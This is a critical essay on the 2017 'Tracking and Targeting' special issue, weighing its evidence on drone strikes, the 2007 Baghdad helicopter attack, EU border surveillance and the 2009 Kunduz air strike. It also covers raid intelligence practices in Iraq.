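# "Tracking and Targeting": the 2017 special issue on security technologies edited by Lucy Suchman, Karolina Follis and Jutta Weber

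## The special issue and the argument of its introduction

"Tracking and Targeting: Sociotechnologies of (In)security" is a special issue of the journal *Science, Technology & Human Values*, published in November 2017. It is about the equipment and routines states use to pick out people they consider dangerous, from drones and border sensors to databases of suspects. Its editors were Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology in the sociology department at Lancaster University in England; Karolina Follis, a political anthropologist in Lancaster's politics department; and Jutta Weber, who works on the philosophy and sociology of technology and was at the University of Paderborn in Germany.

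Four research articles follow the editors' introduction. Follis writes about the European Union's surveillance of its outer borders, and the legal scholar Christiane Wilke writes about a 2009 NATO air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) looks back at the US Navy special operations unit he served with in Iraq. M. C. Elish traces the history and daily labour of American drone crews.

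Four of these six people had met in May 2014 at a Lancaster symposium, "Security by Remote Control". Suchman and Follis organised it, and Weber and Wilke gave papers, according to the report in Allegra Lab's *Security by Remote Control*. The invitation, Lancaster University's *Security by Remote Control* (2013), was mainly about robotic weapons. The organisers observed that some people in that debate saw the human operator as the safeguard against unlawful killing, while others saw the operator as its source. They asked how far speed and automation had already eroded human judgement. The 2017 special issue widened the scope to include policing and borders.

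The editors write from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology and how these affect people. An STS researcher studying a thermal camera also asks who watches the screen, what that person has been trained to look for, and what they have to report afterwards. The camera, watcher, training and report form a sociotechnical system, meaning people, devices, rules and routines that work only together. The "sociotechnologies" of the title are such systems. The brackets in "(in)security" stand for the idea that measures taken to protect some people make others, and sometimes everyone, less safe. *Science, technology, security* (Evans, Leese and Rychnovska, 2020) describes STS as hesitant to analyse security practices and lists the introduction among a few exceptions.

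The principle of distinction, a rule in the law of war that fighters may attack combatants but not civilians, recurs throughout the issue. Soldiers have traditionally told the two apart by whether a person was on the battlefield and by visible signs such as a uniform or a weapon. These signs often fail to identify insurgents who wear no uniform and live among civilians.

### From danger to risk to target

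Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) begin *Tracking and Targeting* with the older picture of security, in which agencies acted on evidence that a particular danger existed. They argue that the United States and its European allies now increasingly act on predicted risks, an approach the editors call pre-emptive security. Police take this approach when they stop a man because his journeys and phone contacts resemble those of past bombers, rather than because they have found explosives in his flat. Since nobody can finish listing the risks, the demand for further measures has no natural end. The legal meaning of an imminent threat has also widened. The geographer Derek Gregory, whom the editors quote, notes that the Obama administration justified drone strikes in Pakistan by a "continuing and imminent threat", and that the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, spoke of elongating the concept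 of imminence.

The editors take this first step from earlier security scholars and do not test it, and the introduction does not compare how agencies worked before and after the shift. Later writers have repeated the claim. *Sensing In/Security*, a collection about sensors, presents the shift as something that two fields have observed and cites the introduction for it. The editors' own summary of Elish's article offers some evidence against a clean break, since it describes US forces in Vietnam firing on sensor readings that they presumed came from the enemy.

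Prediction of this kind seldom needs a name. Only rarely, the editors write, does targeting rest on the positive identification of an individual; far more often it works by profile and category. Their main example is the CIA's programme of targeted killing, which began in Yemen in November 2002 and reached Pakistan in June 2004. It started with named men and moved on to "signatures" or "patterns of life", so that the agency struck people it could not name because their movements, company and habits looked right. (Names are no guarantee either. A note in the introduction gives an analysis by the charity Reprieve, by way of Gregory: repeated strikes aimed at 24 men in Pakistan's tribal areas left 874 other people dead, 142 of them children.)

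The editors' central question is how force turns a person into an enemy and an enemy into a target, a process they call "translation", a term from STS. A body, a phone signal or an overloaded boat appears where an observer thinks it does not belong. The observer reads it as a sign and classifies it under a heading such as "militant", which makes the person behind it something to intercept, seize or kill. People carry out every stage of this process and could have done so differently.

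Some of the categories used to identify targets come from law. The editors draw on Nicola Perugini and Neve Gordon, who argue that the principle of distinction restrains armies but also helps them justify killing non-combatants, because it lets them create in-between figures such as the "human shield". Their example is the Israeli practice in Gaza in 2014 of dropping a small bomb on a building as a warning. Under this procedure, anyone who stayed inside counted as a legitimate target. The editors conclude from this that doubt about who is a civilian gives armies an opportunity to widen the class of people they may attack. This can happen, but doubt can also make a commander hold fire, and the introduction gives no examples of that.

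States once gave war to the army and the control of people's movements to other officials. The editors think this division is disappearing as armies, police forces and border agencies increasingly use the same aerial sensors, biometrics and data mining. The anthropologist Ruben Andersson describes an "illegality industry" of agencies and contractors whose border controls push migrants off the legal routes, and so create the illegal migration that the same agencies then offer to fight.

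The editors end their argument with the claim in the issue's title, that tracking and targeting produce more enmity. They argue that this happens partly because officials keep assigning people to hostile categories and partly because people who suffer an unjust injury want to injure someone in return.

Suchman, Follis and Weber acknowledge that the targets of violence are not invented out of nothing, and that force may in some circumstances be a justified defence against an imminent threat. They aim to trace what has changed and what has continued, not to settle whether today's systems are better or worse than yesterday's. That judgement is hard to avoid, and I doubt that they avoid it.

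By the end of the introduction, Suchman, Follis and Weber hold that the evidence weighs against the growing investment in security technology. Such an argument needs a comparison, either with older weapons or with no operation at all.

### Baghdad, 12 July 2007

The editors illustrate their argument by retelling one incident in a district called New Baghdad. They draw on the gunsight video from a US Apache helicopter, which the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning leaked and WikiLeaks published in 2010. They also use Shuchen Tan's documentary *Permission to Engage* and the testimony of Ethan McCord, an infantryman who reached the scene on foot.

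The helicopter crew were watching men walk in and around a square. Two of the men worked for the news agency Reuters and had cameras on their shoulders, which the crew mistook for weapons. The crew asked with growing urgency for permission to engage, then opened fire. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Permission to Engage* (2012), this first attack killed eight people.

Saeed Chmagh of Reuters was still alive and crawling towards a house. On the recording, the crew urge him to pick up a weapon, which would have allowed them to shoot again. Then a van stopped, and several evidently unarmed men began to lift him into it. The van was blue, but the crew reported a black SUV or "Bongo truck", a vehicle soldiers associated with insurgents, "possibly picking up bodies and weapons". After receiving permission, the crew fired, killing Chmagh and the driver and wounding the driver's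 two small children. When McCord radioed that there were wounded children, the crew replied that it was the adults' fault for bringing their kids into battle. McCord later pointed out that it was a residential neighbourhood.

The editors include details that complicate the story. McCord told Tan that the video shows the outline of an AK-47 and the silhouette of a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, which can bring down a helicopter. He also said that any Iraqi carrying one there should have known how US soldiers would interpret it. The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) captions one still from the film as cameramen in the company of armed insurgents. McCord found a rocket launcher at the scene, according to Truthout's *Soldier at WikiLeaks Scene Says No Attack Was Being Planned*, but he did not believe that an ambush was imminent.

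US soldiers were also targets. McCord's patrol was moving through the same streets, and the crew justified their tracking by the need to protect it. McCord says that on such patrols, rooftop snipers aimed for the throat or the artery in the thigh. As he remembers the rules of engagement, soldiers could fire if they felt threatened by anyone, and many felt threatened when someone merely looked at them.

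The Christian Science Monitor reported that the military's internal investigation found the crews had followed the laws of war. But McCord thinks that the first attack could be justified and that the attack on the van was a war crime.

His division is also useful for judging the editors' argument. The attack on the van is their best evidence, because the recording captures every stage of the translation: the vehicle type, the wrong colour, the guess about what the men were loading, and the permission to fire. The first attack is weaker evidence, because a simpler explanation fits it equally well. The crew saw some weapons that were there and some that were not, near a patrol they had orders to protect, and made a terrible mistake about the cameras.

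The Baghdad incident establishes that such things happen and shows in detail how, but it became public through a leak and cannot establish how often they happen. The Bureau's article adds two more incidents from files concerning the same call sign, "Crazyhorse", though three cases from one call sign are still not enough to establish a rate. Four days after the Baghdad incident, 14 civilians died in an operation by two helicopters in a neighbouring area. In February 2007, a crew killed two insurgents who had tried to surrender, after a military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft. Nobody had misidentified those two men, but a legal ruling kept them in the class of valid targets, which is close to what Perugini and Gordon describe. The Baghdad incident also bears on only part of the argument, because the crew had no database or predictive model, no border agency took part,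 and the nearest thing to a profile was the soldiers' lore about Bongo trucks.

### Whether targeting breeds enemies

The editors make two claims when they write that tracking and targeting generate their own objects. The first is about classification, that a man becomes a "militant" in the records because somebody with authority has called him one. Recordings and files can support this claim, and they do in the case of the van. The second is causal, that strikes turn people who were not fighting into people who are.

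The introduction supports its second claim with testimony and opinion. In Tan's film, the brother of one of the dead journalists says he is ready to kill the next American he meets, and the editors see in this the cycle of targeting perpetuating itself. But this is a grieving man's threat, and they report no act that followed. In the same film, the driver's widow instead accepted a written apology from McCord and a fellow veteran, and asked what good it was to her. The editors also quote a 2009 newspaper article by the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen and the former Army officer Andrew McDonald Exum, who warned that every dead noncombatant in Pakistan meant an alienated family and more recruits for a movement that had grown as the strikes increased. But the causation could run in either direction, since a growing insurgency also gives an air force more targets.

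The issue illustrates the claim but does not measure it. Lindsay, one of the contributors, calls the literature on targeted killing "quite contested" and cites some studies finding that it reduces insurgent violence and others finding that it feeds resentment and recruitment. He leans towards the editors' view because he thinks people join an insurgency more readily to avenge humiliated or injured kin than out of ideology. His unit, however, had no means of measuring what its raids achieved. A proper test would compare recruitment or attacks in places that had suffered strikes with those in similar places that had not. The four articles deal with documents, organisations and work, and none of them makes this comparison.

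### The drone-strike totals

The introduction does contain one set of numbers. By August 2017, the editors report, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, had recorded at least 3,734 drone strikes, which had killed between 6,562 and 9,561 people, 753 to 1,427 of them civilians. The sentence comes straight after their account of the CIA in Yemen and Pakistan, and most readers will take it as the record of that programme. The count is much broader. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Tracking the drone war August 2017* (2017) breaks it down by country, as it stood at the end of that month:

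| Country | Counting from | Strikes or operations | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 2015 | 3,656–3,657 | 3,035–4,095 | 153–268 |
| Pakistan | 2004 | 428 | 2,511–4,020 | 424–969 |
| Yemen | 2001 | 255–277 | 890–1,231 | 166–210 |
| Somalia | 2007 | 55 | 333–500 | 10–38 |

The lowest civilian estimates add up to 753, so the editors evidently used a slightly earlier version of the same running count. More than four in five of the strikes were in Afghanistan, where US forces were flying under military rules in an open war. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Afghanistan* (2017) logs every kind of US air attack, and many of these were not drone strikes. For May 2017, the Bureau's own monitoring had found ten or eleven strikes. A US spokesperson then gave a figure of 398, and the Bureau added the difference to its database.

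The second row is the right one for the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, and it makes the editors' case look stronger. By the low estimates, about one in six of the people killed there were civilians, compared with one in nine in the total the editors quote and one in twenty in Afghanistan.

Another comparison would have supported the editors' argument even better. In July 2016 the US government published figures for 473 counter-terrorism strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015, and Airwars (2016), a group that monitors civilian harm, compared them with the Bureau's. The minimum death tolls were fairly close, at 2,436 for the government and 2,753 for the Bureau, but the government counted 64 to 116 civilians and the Bureau 380 to 801. Most of the disagreement over civilians must be about who the dead were, which is the question at the centre of the editors' argument.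 The totals alone cannot settle which side classified the dead correctly.

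## Evidence from documents: EU border surveillance and the Kunduz air strike

Two of the four articles are based on written records. Follis (2017), in *Vision and Transterritory*, reads papers by EU institutions, parliamentary bodies and campaign groups to find out how Europe watches its outer border. Wilke (2017), in *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, reads the transcript and official reports of the Kunduz air strike. The editors' claim that border control and military targeting share techniques rests largely on comparing these two articles, because the other two deal only with armed forces.

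Both authors use the idea of professional vision, Charles Goodwin's term for the trained, shared way members of a profession see and name what is in front of them. One of Goodwin's cases was the trial of the Los Angeles policemen whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King. Their defence relied on an expert who described the filmed blows to the jury as responses to King's own aggression or disobedience.

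### Stopping people before the border

Follis's clearest example of the mechanism is the land border between Poland and Ukraine. Polish guards use vehicles with long-range thermal cameras, which detect people who are still in Ukraine, sometimes several hundred metres from the border. The Poles report the sighting to Ukrainian guards, who are required by agreements between the two countries to stop the travellers. Since these people never set foot in Poland, no Polish officer has to register them, they cannot ask for asylum there, and they remain "a problem of the Ukrainians". If Ukraine detains them, it does so under Ukrainian law.

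The Polish state has acted on the far side of its legal border without moving it. Follis calls the result transterritory, meaning territory that a state extends by seeing, and therefore acting, beyond its legal border. This extends the guards' reach but makes the border no easier to cross for the people approaching it. The example comes from her earlier book on that border, not from the EU documents, and is the only place in the article where she traces every step from a camera to an arrest.

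Eurosur, the European Border Surveillance System, applies the same idea at sea. The European Parliament approved it in October 2013, just after more than 360 people had died in a shipwreck off the Italian island of Lampedusa. Through Eurosur, national authorities and Frontex, the EU's border agency, share data from satellites, radar, aircraft and other sensors. They watch the border and a "pre-frontier", a term that EU officials coined for the purpose. The 2013 regulation defined the pre-frontier only as the geographical area beyond the external borders, which, read literally, covers the rest of the planet. Another article limited monitoring to areas that risk analysis had identified as likely points of departure or transit, but Follis found no limit on distance and nothing specifying whether the pre-frontier included other countries' land and waters or only the high seas.

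The planning papers are more concrete. In a 2015 study, the European Commission's research centre wanted drones to detect, classify and track "all targets of interest", whatever their size. Examples included a fishing boat with far more people on board than usual and a mobile phone signal in a place where such signals are rare. Hayes and Vermeulen, in a 2012 report that Follis quotes, described plans to watch foreign beaches for signs of preparation, such as tents, huts, parked vehicles and boats on the sand.

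### Rescue, interception and the word "target"

Officials presented Eurosur as a way to save lives. Cecilia Malmström, then the EU commissioner for home affairs, said in 2013 that it would help states to "better track, identify and rescue small vessels at sea". Frontex later reported that ships and aircraft it had deployed to Triton, its operation in the central Mediterranean, were involved in the rescue of 48,405 people between January and November 2016. (Follis dates the post to 10 October of that year, so either the date or the period must be wrong.)

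She does not dispute the number. Drawing on Hayes, Jones and Töpfer, she replies that the Eurosur law did not oblige Frontex or any member state to start a rescue when their sensors found a boat in distress, and that Mediterranean governments had blocked binding rescue clauses in other laws. She adds that the head of Frontex thought search and rescue encouraged people to risk the crossing.

This is a fair point about the Eurosur law, but it doesn't show that the rescue aim was a pretence. The law of the sea separately obliges a ship's captain to help people in distress, and crews plainly did rescue people in 2016. Her argument about who picks people up is better. In 2012, in *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy could not simply return people it had intercepted at sea without examining their claims to protection. A European ship that takes people aboard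 must therefore hear their claims, a duty that using a drone avoids because it takes nobody aboard. Follis expected governments to see the advantage and use aircraft to find the boats, leaving the coastguards of Libya, Morocco or Turkey to collect the passengers. Officials could call this a rescue although it ended in detention.

Follis was writing before drones flew routinely over Europe's borders. In 2016 the EU was still testing them, and Triton used only crewed aircraft. None of the Eurosur documents she read mentioned arming drones. The Italian navy had already flown American Predators, a military type, in its operation Mare Nostrum of 2013–14, so military and border operations did share equipment. But Mare Nostrum was a rescue operation that brought about 140,000 people to safety, although Luisa Marin, whom Follis cites, found that its drones were used mostly for surveillance.

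The word "target" is weak evidence that border surveillance resembles an air strike, since radar operators use it for anything that returns a signal, including ferries. The resemblance lies in what the editors call translation, in which a signal gets a label and somebody acts on the label. But in an air strike everything depends on who the people are, and a mistake cannot be put right, whereas guards can intercept a boat without knowing who is aboard. A refugee and a smuggler on the same overloaded boat are part of the same target, and the harm Follis describes happens because nobody asks which is which before the patrol arrives. The sighting could also lead to a rescue, because her border guard sees on one screen both a boat that may sink and a crowd he is supposed to stop. A gunner looking through a helicopter gunsight has no such choice. The border case therefore supports the editors'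 argument about detection and sorting much more than their argument about the making of enemies.

### The forecast and what followed

Laws and planning papers are good evidence of what officials wanted to see and which duties lawmakers left out, but poor evidence of what a guard does when a faint signal appears on the screen. Follis knew this, and offered part of her argument as a forecast that remote surveillance would become normal, migrants would lose access to asylum, and deaths at sea would probably increase.

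The EU repealed and replaced the 2013 regulation in 2019, according to the European Parliament's summary of the new law, *European Border and Coast Guard* (2019). The law, which has the same title, keeps Eurosur and the pre-frontier. Its new definition requires the pre-frontier to be relevant for managing the borders through risk analysis and situational awareness, but still sets no geographical limit.

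She was largely right about interception. Chemlali and Jørgensen's *Eyes in the Sky* summarises a Human Rights Watch investigation of Frontex drones over the Mediterranean. Frontex used them to watch migrant boats and passed the information to the Libyan coastguard, which took the passengers back to Libya. One passenger, whom the investigators call Abu Laila, remembered the drone circling for about five minutes around noon. Two hours later a boat appeared, and "it was the Libyans". Il Post's *Nel Mediterraneo ormai i migranti si respingono con i droni* (2025) reported that the Frontex system bypassed the rescue charities and helped Libya and Tunisia intercept boats more effectively.

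Detecting a boat has not guaranteed that it gets help. More than 600 people died when a vessel sank off Pylos, Greece, in June 2023. According to *Digital Patrolling* (Fill 2025), it has become increasingly clear that aerial patrols had detected the vessel long before it sank.

The forecast about deaths is harder to check. Chemlali and Jørgensen write that the rescue rate falls as contact with ships becomes rarer, but they give no figures. Follis's numbers come from before the drones. Recorded deaths and disappearances rose from 3,771 in 2015 to 4,899 in 2016, while arrivals by sea fell from over a million to just under 360,000. Deaths therefore rose steeply relative to arrivals, but an agreement with Turkey had also sharply cut the number of people taking the short route to Greece, which left a larger share on the long one to Italy. A proper test would compare deaths per attempted crossing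 on the same route, with and without aerial surveillance.

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed another new law, listed in InfoEUROPA's *Propuesta de Reglamento Frontex* (2026) as a recast of the Frontex regulation. It would raise the agency's standing corps to 30,000 officers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026), and Parliament has yet to debate it. The campaign group Protect Not Surveil, in *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), reads the text as letting Eurosur carry personal data, including facial images, in cases officials deem exceptional. If that reading is right, the system would start to pick out individuals as well as boats, which would bring border surveillance closer to the military practice the editors compare it with.

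### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

Wilke uses records of people at work: a transcript of the radio traffic, a leaked clip of the video, and a 550-page report by a German parliamentary committee that interviewed dozens of witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights' later judgment, *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), adds a timeline of events.

On the afternoon of 3 September, Taliban fighters near Kunduz hijacked two tankers carrying fuel for NATO forces. At about 6.15 p.m. the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the river, roughly seven kilometres from a German base. Tractors could not move them, so the Taliban told people from nearby villages to bring containers and take fuel to lighten the load.

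The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had two sources of information. The first was an Afghan informant on the telephone. The interpreter who spoke to him had no security clearance and could not enter the command post, so an officer carried questions and answers back and forth. The second was video from an American B-1 bomber, which found the trucks shortly after midnight and left at 12.48 a.m., low on fuel.

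NATO headquarters would send replacement aircraft only for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers facing the enemy. Klein declared troops in contact at about 1 a.m., though he had no soldiers at the river. Wilke points out that the declaration brought the planes and, together with the claim of an imminent threat, also let Klein order a strike that his superiors would normally have had to approve.

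Two American F-15E jets arrived about ten minutes later. A video link carried their infrared pictures to the command post, so the pilots and the German officers were watching the same dark spots around the trucks. The German air controller had told the pilots that the people they would see were insurgents, but the pilots were not convinced. "Dude, we can't bomb that," one said to the other. One pilot repeated the controller's word "hostile" and then took it back, but only in conversation between the cockpits. The pilots asked what had happened to the drivers. They repeatedly offered to fly low over the sandbank to scatter the people before bombing the trucks.

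The controller refused. He told the pilots that everyone there was hostile and that the people, not the trucks, were the target. When they pressed him on whether the threat was imminent, he said yes and explained that the insurgents would unload the fuel and regroup, and were "probably attacking" the base. Klein turned down the heavier bombs the pilots had recommended. At 1.49 a.m. the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs, and the fuel exploded.

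The low pass might have driven people away. In *Seeing like a military*, a post on Geographical Imaginations, Derek Gregory quotes a villager who told Amnesty International that people had fled when they heard aircraft earlier that night, and had come back for the fuel when nothing happened.

Wilke explains the disagreement as a clash between two kinds of professional vision. The pilots had absorbed a July 2009 directive from the NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, that put protecting civilians ahead of small victories. The Germans had lost two soldiers to a suicide attack in June, felt besieged, and saw the tankers as potential bombs. The principle of distinction separates combatants from civilians, but Klein asked about "uninvolved" persons and counted everyone close to the trucks as involved. He also thought that only insurgents and their supporters would be outdoors on a night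 in Ramadan. Habibe Erfan, a member of the regional government who investigated at the request of residents, answered that people get up before dawn in Ramadan to eat, and that the poor do not pass up free fuel.

The transcript is the issue's best evidence for the editors' argument about how people become targets, because it preserves the doubts as well as the decision. But the two groups differed in their information as well as their professional vision. The Germans had an informant who kept telling them that there were no civilians, and the pilots knew of him only through the controller's assurances. People with different information can read a picture differently whatever their training. Many of the pilots' doubts were also about the rules of engagement, under which they could see no imminent threat, rather than about who the people were.

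Wilke also traces the German reading to a colonial history in which Europeans seldom granted civilian status to non-Europeans. The record does contain crude assumptions about Ramadan and Pashtun custom, but the link to colonial history is her interpretation. Her own material complicates it, since two Afghan district managers thanked NATO for the strike, and one of them suspected that no "uninvolved Afghan" would have been there at that hour.

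### Counting the dead

The base reported 56 dead, all Taliban, although nobody had counted bodies. Officers had estimated that 70 people were near the trucks and assumed that such bombs kill 80 per cent of those nearby. They could not tell from this calculation who the dead were, and the claim that none were civilians came from the belief that had justified the strike. When a German team reached the sandbank at 12.34 p.m., almost eleven hours after the strike, the bodies were gone. Villagers had carried away and buried their dead, but Klein took the absence of bodies as a sign that insurgents had cleared the site.

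Wilke collects the later counts:

| Who counted | Published | Total | Civilians | Taliban or other fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German base at Kunduz | 4 September 2009 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| NATO force (first inquiry) | 6 September 2009 | 125 | not given | at least 24 |
| Afghan government | 10 September 2009 | 99 | 30 | 69 |
| UN mission | 10 September 2009 | 109 | 74 | 35 |
| Amnesty International | 30 October 2009 | 142 | 83 | not given |
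| Habibe Erfan | November 2009 | 179 | 113 | not given |
| German parliamentary committee | October 2011 | 50 | "few" | "many" |

She gives the range as 50 to 179 people killed, but the committee's majority wrote of about 50 victims "dead or injured", so its count of the dead must have been lower. It arrived at 50 because the video clearly showed about that many people and because about 50 names appeared on every list of victims. Counting only the names on every list gives a minimum, since it leaves out anyone whom even one investigator missed. Four of the lists held between 74 and 113 names each. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the German government paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people.

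The majority distrusted interviews in the villages because it thought families would not admit to having Taliban relatives. That worry was reasonable, but Erfan also had other evidence. School records showed that 25 or 26 of the dead were schoolchildren, and 60 to 70 victims had voter cards for an election that the Taliban were boycotting. A voter card doesn't prove that a man was not a fighter, but it is better evidence than how far he was from a truck.

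Wilke concludes that civilians "don't simply exist" and that people produce them by interpreting images. This is persuasive about the label "civilian", which changed with the person applying it. It is less persuasive about the dead, because a child's age in a school register did not depend on what Klein saw on his screen. The counts vary, but they are not equally accurate, and the count of zero was wrong even by the German prosecutor's later findings.

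Like the Baghdad recording, the Kunduz record cannot show how often such errors happen. It is this detailed because the strike became a scandal in Germany, where senior officials resigned over misleading information, and a strike that nobody disputes does not lead to a 550-page report. No drones took part in the strike, as Gregory stresses in a later post on Geographical Imaginations.

### The rulings

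NATO's investigation board faulted Klein. According to the leaked findings in Geographical Imaginations, it judged one informant plus aerial video "inadequate" for such a complex target, and found that there was no intelligence of a specific threat to the base that night. NATO suspended the German air controller and demoted the two pilots who had doubted the strike but carried it out. The German defence ministry blocked any penalty for Klein.

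Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal case in April 2010. His reasoning, as set out by the European Court of Human Rights, bears on Wilke's argument. He accepted that the villagers who had come to take fuel, and even those who had helped the Taliban with the trucks, counted as civilians, so he did not adopt Klein's category of the "involved". But the legal test was what Klein had expected when he gave the order, and the prosecutor believed that Klein had expected only insurgents. The prosecutor added that even several dozen civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate to the military gain.

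The families' claim for compensation depended on the video. According to a study by Kolanoski, summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Undoing the Legal Capacities of a Military Object*, the regional court in Bonn asked what a trained military viewer would have made of the footage. The judges considered it separately from everything else that Klein knew and did that night, which left them with only infrared dots. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim on 6 October 2016, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*.

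Abdul Hanan, whose sons of twelve and eight had died at the river, had already taken Germany to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2016. He complained about the investigation, so the judges did not rule on whether the strike itself was lawful. According to the press release reprinted as *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021), they found unanimously in February 2021 that Germany had not violated the right to life. But they also held that Germany had been obliged to investigate, in part because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its soldiers in Afghanistan. Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, called the finding of no violation unconvincing and thought that the ruling on the duty to investigate might extend the convention's protection.

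That second finding also matters for the Mediterranean. In the Italian case of 2012, the court applied European obligations to officials who had intercepted people at sea, and in this case it applied them to soldiers who had called in an air strike abroad. Neither ruling settles whether those obligations also apply when a Frontex drone reports a boat's position and a Libyan crew arrests the passengers, who never meet a European official.

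## Evidence from observation and interviews: raids in Iraq and US drone crews

Routine operations seldom leave as much written material for outsiders to read as the Kunduz strike did, and the two remaining articles study them through the people who carry them out. One is about a raiding unit in Iraq, and the other is about US Air Force crews who fly drones from bases in the United States.

### A desk in Anbar

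Lindsay, an academic and naval reservist, went on active duty in 2007 and spent six months at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar, a mostly Sunni province in western Iraq. The force had about 400 people and took its outlook from the SEALs, the Navy's commandos. From the headquarters he observed more than 200 raids, which ended in over 300 captures. His colleagues knew he was a researcher, but he could not record in rooms full of classified material.

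He was the unit's "nonlethal effects officer" and coordinated its dealings with tribal leaders, its civil projects and some of its intelligence work. He argued, often without success, that this work might do more for stability than raids. The fighting in Anbar had already died down. Tribes that once resisted the occupation had turned on Al-Qaeda in Iraq, and a Marine force of about 30,000 was concentrating on security and reconstruction. But the task force had its own chain of command and could choose its own missions.

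### The cycle as designed

The SEALs wanted to work like Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the secretive organisation that hunted insurgent leaders across Iraq. JSOC's method was a cycle called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse (F3EA). General Stanley McChrystal, whose later directive on civilians influenced the pilots at Kunduz, developed it with his intelligence director, Michael Flynn.

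In *Employing ISR*, Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) explain how the targeting cycle should run. An informant or an intercepted call supplies a lead, and aircraft watch the suspect until analysts can give his exact location. A team then captures or kills him and collects his papers, phone and computer. Interrogators question any prisoners, and analysts use the results to choose whom to look for next. No single source is enough, because an intercept may locate a phone without revealing who is holding it, and a camera can follow a man without identifying him.

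Flynn and colleagues call the last two steps, exploiting and analysing, the "main effort". They normally preferred capture to killing, since prisoners can answer questions. They also recommended patience. Surveillance crews spent more than 600 hours watching the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of Al-Qaeda in Iraq, before the air strike that killed him. They wanted commanders to concentrate their aircraft on a few targets and reject "fair-sharing" between units, even if some units got none. Their article gives the designers' view of the cycle and covers successes in much more detail than mistakes.

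### What happened to the data

Lindsay uses the idea of data friction to describe the Anbar unit's work. The term is the historian Paul Edwards's, and it means the effort and error that arise whenever data move between people, formats or machines. The task force's file server held over a million files and gained an average of 526 a day, half of them copies of files already there. A new SEAL team arrived every six months. Each team tended to put its predecessors' work into folders with names like "Rob's stuff", and built nearly the same material again.

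Some of the loss was deliberate. To protect sensitive sources, technicians removed the details of where a report had come from, and might disguise a telephone intercept as information from an agent. The analyst who received the report therefore had less evidence for deciding whether to believe it.

The unit's informants talked about local politics and why men fought or changed sides. The SEALs who met them had recently been retrained for the job, and they mainly asked about and reported on suspects. Other information stayed in a separate computer system or went unrecorded. The SEALs' reports could be hopelessly vague, for instance that the man with a moustache and a dishdasha (an ordinary long robe) was a terrorist. When colleagues raised doubts, the answer was "My sources don't lie!"

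The task force used drones only for surveillance. Junior staff watched the video for hours and saved whatever they found interesting in a folder named after the target of the day, usually a code name. Nobody indexed the clips by place, so an analyst who later wanted to see a particular street as it was in March would have had to guess which suspect somebody was following there at the time.

Analysts also drew charts of who knew whom, which were meant to help commanders see which people held an insurgent network together. But the unit's subordinate teams started with names they already had, from earlier SEAL teams, Marines, Iraqi police or informants, and built the charts outwards. A line marked "associated" could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator. Lindsay cites a case from Afghanistan in which a special operations unit mistook a local political operative for an insurgent using a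 pseudonym, followed the phone intercepts, and attacked an election convoy.

Headquarters divided its "top-ten" target list evenly among its three subordinate units, although the insurgency was not equally active in their areas, because the staff wanted to avoid the appearance of favouritism. Flynn and colleagues had warned against sharing out aircraft in the same way.

Once a name had reached a slide with a photograph and a summary, few people questioned it. The pilots at Kunduz had at least argued with the controller about what they saw. In Anbar the intelligence staff, whom the SEALs ranked below themselves, mostly kept quiet about their doubts, though Lindsay seldom saw anyone order them to. The subordinate units submitted their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to object. If headquarters did object that the intelligence was weak, the units could answer that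 the raid would be good practice for their Iraqi partners. The legal officer before Lindsay's time had looked for reasons to refuse missions, but her successor, a corporate lawyer in civilian life, looked for ways to approve them. When the commander refused a raid, the most likely reason was the danger to his own men.

The cycle usually broke down after the raid. JSOC took trained interrogators along, but the Anbar unit left its own at the base. The SEALs valued captured papers more as evidence for a conviction than as a source of leads. By the time analysts had worked through the papers, the team that seized them had often moved on. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name. A SEAL who heard that a prisoner knew nothing might ask why, then, the team would have risked their lives to capture him.

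### How friction helped the raids

The disorder slowed the analysts, but the raids went on. Lindsay explains this by what the staff repaired. When a file was missing or two formats did not match, they fixed whatever the next raid needed. Nobody was waiting for an account of tribal politics, so the staff did not repair the channels that could have supplied one. The surviving data were mostly about suspects, which made the province look full of men to capture. In his terms, friction gave the unit traction, because the staff had to keep making choices to get anything done, and each choice favoured raids.

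His best evidence is the contrast within the unit between planning a raid and identifying who lived in the house. The planning worked well, with shared maps, code words and radio beacons that the SEALs had practised with for eighteen months. A planning mistake could get one of them shot the same night, whereas a mistake about who lived in the house had no immediate consequences for the task force, although an angry cousin might join the insurgency later.

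The importance of the friction is harder to judge. SEALs with a perfect database might have raided just as often, because they had trained to raid and were free to choose their missions. Lindsay partly concedes this when he writes that technology enabled and amplified the problem but did not create it. The friction clearly kept the unit from finding out that it might be wrong. To learn whether raids caught the men on the list, somebody would have had to collect records from each office, work out its private codes and reformat everything by hand, then repeat the process a few weeks later.

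The cycle also did not require such a narrow view. An article in Small Wars Journal on a later version, which adds "disseminate" at the end, calls it equally effective in lethal and non-lethal work. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025) summarises a piece by the firm Grey Dynamics, which values the cycle for joining intelligence to operations. Lindsay's evidence counts against one unit's use of the cycle, but it does not show how well the cycle works when a unit uses it better.

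### Whether the raids worked

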